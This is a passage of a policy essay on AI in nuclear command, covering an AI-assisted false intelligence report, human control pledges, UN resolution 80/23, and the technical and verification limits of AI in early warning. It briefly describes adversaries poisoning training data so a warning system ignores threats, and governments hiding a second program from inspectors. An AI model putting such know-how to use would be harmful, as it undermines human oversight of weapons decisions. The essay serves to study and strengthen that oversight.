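Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the episode all too believable. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident and harder for anyone to see the source.

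CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that U.S. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. Three Democratic senators asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. In their letter, described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they trace the false report to Special Operations Command Pacific but offer no independent proof.

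This was not a nuclear decision, where a similar error might be less likely but harder to correct. A single analyst with a chatbot could not easily produce matching satellite and radar evidence of an attack. But the officials in this case had time to investigate a slow-moving ship, and aircraft, unlike missiles, can turn around.

The case also came to light because somebody caught the error, so it does not show how many other AI-assisted reports contained mistakes that nobody looked for.

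### When the machine is right and the person is wrong

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

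In December 2024, another cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, mistook two American jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles, shot down one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other, according to Task & Purpose. The strike group's staff first saw a sign of trouble when its military lawyer noticed that a display marked one of the supposed missiles as friendly, Air Force Times (2025) reported. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Iranian-backed Houthis had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months, so the crew had good reason to expect another. The *Gettysburg* is a less clear example than the *Vincennes*, because a crew's mistake can begin with faulty equipment, but it does show how strongly people's expectations can shape what they see.

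The same thing could happen with a nuclear warning. Officers who have seen only false alarms may explain away a real attack, and in a severe crisis, officers who expect an attack may dismiss a reading that contradicts that expectation.

A wrongly rejected warning does less harm to a country that plans to ride out an attack than to one that relies on launch on warning, so the first country can give its officers more freedom to doubt the machine.

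The cadets' results suggest that commanders need to deal separately with two errors, following bad advice and failing to use good advice. Whatever made the cadets better at resisting bad advice did not measurably improve their use of good advice. Telling crews only to be more skeptical may prevent one kind of accident while making the other more likely.

### How to test for effective control

These causes and cases suggest five questions about any post where a person is supposed to exercise control. Can the person see the underlying data? Can they check it against an independent source? Do they have enough time to do both? Does the process stop if they refuse? Have they practiced refusing?

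| Post | Underlying data | Independent source | Time | Refusal stops the process | Practice in refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warning officers | Mostly available | Usually, since satellites and radars work differently | Minutes | Largely; NORAD's "no" ended the alert of 3 June 1980 | Real false alarms provide some |
| American president | Summaries | Only through advisers | Less than 10 minutes under launch on warning | Yes | Not publicly known |
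| American launch crew | None, only the order and its codes | No; other crews receive the same message | About two minutes | No; other crews can launch the missiles | Not publicly known |
| Officers at a Russian reserve command post after losing contact | Detector readings | Another post, if one answers | Not publicly known | Yes at that post, but another might launch | Not publicly known |

The warning officers come closest to passing all five tests, which is consistent with their having caught the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The launch crew fails at least four, partly by design, because the Air Force does not want one frightened or disloyal crew to be able to block a valid order.

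Not every post in a chain of command needs to be able to recognize a false warning and stop the process. One such post may be enough, and adding posts that can do neither only causes delay. If every post had a veto, genuine orders would fail too often, as they would if all five launch votes were required. It makes more sense to give the power to refuse to the warning centers and the president's advisers, who have the evidence.

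Commanders could measure the last item, practice, fairly directly by inserting false warnings and invalid orders into exercises without telling participants which ones were false. If a group of officers rejected 59 false cases in a row, their commander could be about 95 percent confident that they accept fewer than one in 20, because officers who accept one in 20 would reject 59 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. The exercises would also need genuine warnings, or officers could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

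Lyell and Coiera's finding gives another reason to try this, since crews that regularly see a machine make mistakes in training may trust it less blindly afterwards. But officers who know they are in an exercise risk nothing by refusing, so the results would probably overstate how often they would refuse in a real crisis. Convincing them that the warning was real would make the test better, but it would also be reckless, as the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979 showed.

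The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the November issue of its magazine *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad political principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The five questions are based on the same premise, that a principle has little effect until it changes how a command post works. But a military could apply the questions to its own posts without anyone else's consent, whereas an agreement needs terms that rivals will accept and, ideally, can check.

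Some of the questions would be much harder than others to write into such an agreement. Governments could exchange descriptions of where their procedures stop and wait for a person, and they could commit to plans that give leaders more time. They would be far less willing to let a rival examine the data on their officers' screens. No inspector could confirm from a visit that an officer with the right to refuse would feel free to use it.

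## Official commitments to human control and the arrival of AI

The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. When the UN General Assembly cited such promises in December 2025, it named only these four of the nine nuclear-armed states and urged others to make similar declarations. The promises differ in legal force and in how much of the chain from warning to launch they cover. Some cover only the decision to use the weapons, while AI is more likely to be introduced in the earlier steps, where machines already collect and sort the evidence.

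### What the nuclear powers have said

The United States, Britain and France share the broadest national pledge. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025), which a French diplomat delivered at the UN for all three, they promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, and call this a long-standing commitment. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 contained nearly the same words, so the American part of the pledge has survived a change of president. The pledge is still a policy, so a later government could drop it without asking the legislature.

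American law is narrower. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that show an order is genuine and the requirement that people act to carry out a president's decision. The provision does not ban any particular design. A stricter bill from 2023 would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it expired without becoming law.

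China's promise dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was political and was not backed by a treaty.

Xi discussed AI again with President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the talks on CNBC. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he ranked the agreement among the trip's major achievements. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for superintelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for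 major military actions".

Taken literally, Bessent's words are weaker than the 2024 statement, because they imply that the machine makes the decision and people are "involved" in it, whereas Biden and Xi spoke of human control. But Bessent was speaking off the cuff and may not have meant that distinction. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". No written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

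Vladimir Putin has spoken about the issue but has made no commitment. On 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, he recounted Stanislav Petrov's handling of the 1983 false alarm. Vesti, a Russian state news site, quotes him as saying that any algorithm would have treated the data as unambiguous grounds for launching on warning. He also called the limits on AI in security "a question of humanity's survival".

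Putin's remark concerns the assessment of a warning, which the US–China statement leaves out. It overstates the history, because several levels of officers and a radar check still stood between the computer's alarm and a launch order. A programmer could also have written a rule to distrust an attack by only five missiles, although someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and Petrov distrusted the alarm without one. Putin announced no change to Russian procedure, and his remark is not binding.

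### The resolution that no nuclear power supported

Mexico tried to turn these scattered statements into a common standard. In July 2025 it began consultations on a draft resolution about AI in nuclear command, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demand that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for those weapons, including systems that use AI.

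The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks them to voluntarily explain how they carry out those policies, "without prejudice to national security". The resolution uses the word "demands" but is not legally binding.

The draft passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, list the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The full UN General Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

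The three Western powers opposed a demand for human control a month after restating their own commitment to it. The only reason they gave was that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. Dislike of UN rules on military AI may also have influenced at least the United States. It voted against a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which the same committee approved, although it had voted for a similar text a year earlier. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

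Russia objected on different grounds in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss such a sensitive matter first, as part of a wider conversation about strategic stability. He also called the resolution premature because countries share no definition of AI or of human control, which would leave any commitment open to varied interpretations.

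This last objection has some force, since the existing pledges use different terms for human control and define none of them. But it is a better argument for agreeing on definitions than for avoiding the subject. Russia could also have published its own definition and made a pledge using it.

The states that abstained gave milder reasons. In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani write that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text did not address risks outside command systems or differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose about them. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities.

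Some supporters also had doubts. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted in favor but said that the text did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field. It abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical limits because malfunction and intrusion are risks of digital systems generally. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to seek agreement, and that the nuclear powers had still not supported it.

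The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 with a declaration calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story. The declaration's warning about AI explicitly mentions early warning systems.

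### Which steps the words protect

Most of these texts would allow a government to automate much of the chain from detecting an attack to carrying out an order. The table compares the texts with the steps in that chain.

| Statement | Force | Steps that the wording clearly covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | National policy | Informing the decision, making it and executing it | Which actions are "critical" |
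| American defense act, fiscal year 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Checking that an order is genuine; carrying it out | Detection and assessment |
| United States and China, 2024 | Joint political statement | The decision to use the weapons | Every other step |
| Bessent on the Trump–Xi talks, 2026 | Oral remark | Major military actions | What "involved" means; whether warning counts |
| China on the same talks, 2026 | Official account | AI in general | What control requires at any particular step |
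| Putin, October 2026 | Oral remark | None, although he discussed assessment | Everything |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Non-binding resolution | Command, control and communications as a whole | Whether early warning is included |
| Parties to the ban treaty, 2026 | Political appeal by countries without nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons as a whole, with early warning named as a risk | What control requires at any particular step |

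"Informing" is the most important word in the three-country pledge. An officer's judgment that an attack is real informs the president's decision, and so does the list of options on the president's screen. On any ordinary reading, the pledge therefore requires people to take part in assessing warnings and preparing options. It is the only statement by nuclear powers that clearly covers those steps.

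It is less clear how far the pledge applies to detection. American satellites and computers can already detect a launch and notify the command posts without anyone acting. Either the three governments do not regard this as a critical action, or they think people are sufficiently involved because people set the thresholds and watch the data. Both interpretations would also fit much new automation. The words "control and involvement" also do not require the process to stop and wait for a person, which is what "human in the loop" means in the strict sense.

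Under the US–China wording, a computer could detect an attack, declare it real and recommend a single response with a countdown running. The two countries could still say that a human had controlled the decision, as long as the president authorized the response. Podvig was concerned about the steps before that authorization, when someone assesses the warning and, in Russia, issues the preliminary command. None of the statements mentions such intermediate orders, which bring weapons closer to use without firing them.

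The texts also leave largely unspecified when the human decision has to happen. If the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic version of Perimeter, it could have argued that the leader who switched the system on had controlled the decision, and that the machine had not "autonomously" initiated anything. The three-country pledge would be harder to reconcile with such a system, because nobody would have been involved in executing the launch. Requiring a new human act after the events that call for it would remove the ambiguity.

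### Where AI is entering

Nuclear command has relied on computers for decades, but mostly on programs that follow rules an engineer wrote. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems that learn from large datasets to make predictions or generate text. These systems may find patterns that nobody thought to program, but for the same reason, their designers may be unable to explain a particular result.

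Public evidence of AI in nuclear command is thin. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks. Revisiting that article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they think that nuclear applications are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though they cite cybersecurity for command networks as an example of continuing progress. The department is mainly interested in planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They also see modest progress on commitments to human control and call China's 2024 statement a valuable first step that they had argued for.

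The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, sounds more alarmed. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already entering parts of "the nuclear enterprise". She includes intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, which may influence nuclear decisions without belonging to the command system. This broader scope explains much of the difference between the two accounts. She does not identify any nuclear system that now runs on AI.

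American commanders have described their plans for AI in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping the AI subordinate to human authority. He was describing what the command intended to do, not equipment already in service.

More detail is available about early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. In 2024, the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts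 might miss.

| Use of AI | Where it would act | Public status | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting command networks from intruders | Throughout the chain | Work under way in the United States | Miss an intruder, or cut off a healthy link |
| Removing false missile tracks | Detection | In development in 2024 | Keep a false track, or discard a real missile |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Detection and assessment | Plans announced in September 2026 | Find a pattern that isn't there |
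| Spotting faulty sensors | Detection and assessment | Proposal | Dismiss good data as a fault |
| Predicting faults in missiles and launchers | Monitoring the forces | Possible use | Send a repair team for nothing, or miss a fault |
| Routing and checking messages | Sending orders | Possible use | Delay, lose or misdirect an order |
| Planning and intelligence analysis | Assessment and decision | In use for conventional war | Mislead leaders or narrow their options |

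Maintenance would be the easiest place to start using AI. Minuteman crews and repair teams have produced decades of alarm codes and fault reports, and a program could learn which combinations tend to come before a failure. A technician could easily check its advice by opening the equipment. Most errors would only require a trip to the silo, but a program that wrongly marked many missiles as unavailable could distort the count that commanders give the president.

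Using AI to handle messages calls for more caution. A program might choose the best surviving radio link or flag an order with an unusual pattern. But codes already provide an exact test of whether an order is genuine, and it would make little sense to replace that with a statistical guess. An AI that only picked the route could be useful if it could not change or withhold the message.

Planning tools are the hardest to keep outside the nuclear system. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran, and an analyst's chatbot produced the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A similar report about a nuclear-armed country could reach the president's advisers through ordinary intelligence channels during a crisis, even if nobody had approved an AI for nuclear command. A rule that applied only to equipment labeled as nuclear command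 would not prevent this.

### More data, faster checks and a little more time

Early-warning satellites and radars collect more data than analysts can easily examine in a few minutes. Agahi argues that AI could sort this data faster and help operators concentrate on credible threats. American computers already compare suspected launches with the heat signatures of known missiles, and AI could perhaps make finer distinctions.

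The argument for using AI to monitor the sensors is even stronger, because equipment failures caused several of the best-known false alarms. A program trained on normal traffic would probably have detected the random twos in NORAD's messages in June 1980, but so would the simple check that NORAD added afterwards, so AI is most useful for detecting faults that no one has written a check for.

Faster assessment could also give leaders more time to decide. If software shortened the assessment by three minutes and every other step took as long as before, a president who would otherwise have 10 minutes to decide would have 13.

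But faster computing cannot speed up the most valuable check, radar confirmation. An AI could reach a confident conclusion from the satellite data alone, several minutes before radar confirmation arrived. Officers who acted on that conclusion would gain time by giving up the second sensor. The saved minutes help only if someone uses them to wait, ask questions or call the other side.

Williams doubts that leaders would keep the time that AI saves. She argues that AI may compress decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. The General Assembly expressed the same concern about "shortened action and response windows". Whether leaders gain time depends on how commanders use a faster system. They could schedule the president's call for the same moment and add a further check before it, or they could hold the call earlier and expect an earlier answer.

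### Learning to recognize an attack that has never happened

The main technical objection is that an AI has no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, because every warning of one so far has been false. A program that always answered "no attack" would be right about every past warning but would miss a real attack.

The objection applies more to some tasks than to others. Satellites have observed many thousands of missile launches, so engineers have plenty of examples for teaching a program to recognize a rocket, but none for teaching it to distinguish the start of a nuclear war from an exercise, an accident or a fault. Agahi similarly notes that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether one is a threat.

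Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a program trained on them learns what the people who wrote the simulations expected. Such a program might well have classified the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 as real.

Even the task with plenty of data is hard to test to the necessary standard. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a program mistakes fewer than one ordinary launch in 100,000 for an attack. They need *n* launches without a single mistake, where

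(1 − 1/100,000)^*n* = 0.05,

which gives *n* ≈ 300,000. If the satellites see 20 launches a day, collecting that many takes about 41 years. Recordings of past launches would help, although older sensors may have recorded them differently. A program that only just met the standard would still produce a false attack about once every 14 years at that rate. Other checks would have to catch it.

Unexplained errors make those checks harder. If a conventional program reports 2,020 missiles, an engineer can trace the number back through the code and circuits. A learned model may contain millions or billions of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a reason an officer could examine. During an attack, the officer could compare the model's output with other evidence but probably couldn't find out how the model produced it.

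That makes it especially important that the other evidence is separate. A program that merges satellite and radar data can weaken the independence that makes two sensors valuable. In the earlier example with invented numbers, false agreement in one of every hundred false alarms cut the chance that a double alarm was real from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. Officers who saw just the merged result would have no way to notice the false agreement. Keeping the original satellite and radar displays beside the program's assessment would let officers compare the two sensors themselves, if they had time.

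Mennesson and Harjani also warn that an enemy could poison the training data by slipping in altered examples, which might make a system ignore particular threats. The change could be subtle enough to stay hidden until a crisis. They add that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on recommendations that look more objective than a person's opinion, a problem known as automation bias.

Sensor monitoring is one of the most attractive uses of AI, but a program trained on peacetime breakdowns could mistake an attack on the sensors for a breakdown. An attacker might begin by blinding satellites or jamming radars. The least dangerous arrangement would probably let the software mark a sensor as possibly unreliable but never delete its report. A mistaken mark would then cause some delay, but it would not hide a real attack.

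### Fail-safe reviews

Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to address these questions through fail-safe reviews rather than another general promise of human control. She defines these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear and related systems. They are meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. The idea predates modern AI. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, led such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

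AI would change what the reviewers have to examine. According to Williams, earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. None of these assumptions is safe for a model that learned its behavior from data. Williams also says that few AI developers know how nuclear forces work, and that many of the officials and operators responsible for those forces know little about the newest AI.

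A review of this kind would have to begin by listing where AI is in use, including in the intelligence and planning tools outside the command system that supply it with information. Reviewers could then trace how a false result would pass from one step to the next and identify who could question it. An outsider with full access to NORAD before June 1980 could have asked why it tested its communication lines with an attack message.

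The proposal has a practical advantage over a treaty, since a government can review its own system without revealing secrets to a rival or waiting for one to agree. But a review only helps if the government acts on the results. After a circuit card cut off a squadron of missiles in 1998, experts recommended precautions, but the Air Force did not adopt all of them. The same fault disabled fifty missiles in 2010. The government would also need to repeat the review whenever a contractor replaced or retrained a model, which could happen much more often than the military replaces a radar.

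### Why outsiders can hardly check a pledge

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that other countries can count, such as silos, bombers and submarines, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can visit. A promise about who assesses a warning concerns software, wiring and officers' written instructions, which satellites cannot photograph.

To check such a promise, inspectors would have to see the program that handles warning data, its connections to the command posts, and the procedures for using its results. A military has good reason to refuse, because the same knowledge would help an enemy deceive the sensors or break into the network. Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear command systems are isolated and opaque by design. The secrecy that protects these systems from attack would also make a broken pledge hard to detect.

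Giving inspectors access would not prove that a government was keeping its commitment to human control either. The government could show them one version of a program and run another. Engineers can reduce this risk with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. If the installed program's fingerprint matched the approved program's, the software would almost certainly be the same. But the fingerprint would not reveal a second program on another computer, or a cable that bypassed the officer who was supposed to approve the result. The government could also change the system after the inspectors left.

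Even an honest government could not tell from examining its own learned model how the model would respond to every possible attack, and neither could inspectors with a complete copy. Both could test the model on examples, but, like its designers, they would have too few realistic ones.

Procedures are even harder to verify. A rule may require an officer to confirm each warning, while everyone at the post understands that confirmation is a formality. No document or inspection would reveal this with certainty. Some evidence comes out through budgets, procurement records, congressional testimony and former officers. Danwatch learned a great deal about the bunker at Object 1335 this way, but could not establish whether an officer there still decides. The United States publishes more about its systems than Russia does, so these methods would expose an American violation more easily than a Russian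 one.

How hard a violation is to detect also depends on what a government has automated. A country that automated retaliation to deter an attack would want its enemies to know and might announce it, but a country that let an AI assess warnings to save a few minutes would have no such reason to disclose it. The least visible violations would therefore probably occur in the early steps of the chain, which the US–China statement does not cover.

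An unverifiable promise can still have some effect at home. An engineer asked to connect a model's output directly to the alert system can cite the policy and object, and a legislator can ask a general under oath whether the system complies. Governments also have reason to keep the promise, because no leader wants a computer to start a war by mistake. These pressures are strongest where people can ask questions without being punished, and they give a rival little reassurance during a crisis. More detailed wording would help even without inspections. If a government named the exact points at which its procedures stop and wait for a person, its officers would have specific requirements to uphold, and the government would find it harder to remove one of those points and claim that nothing had changed.
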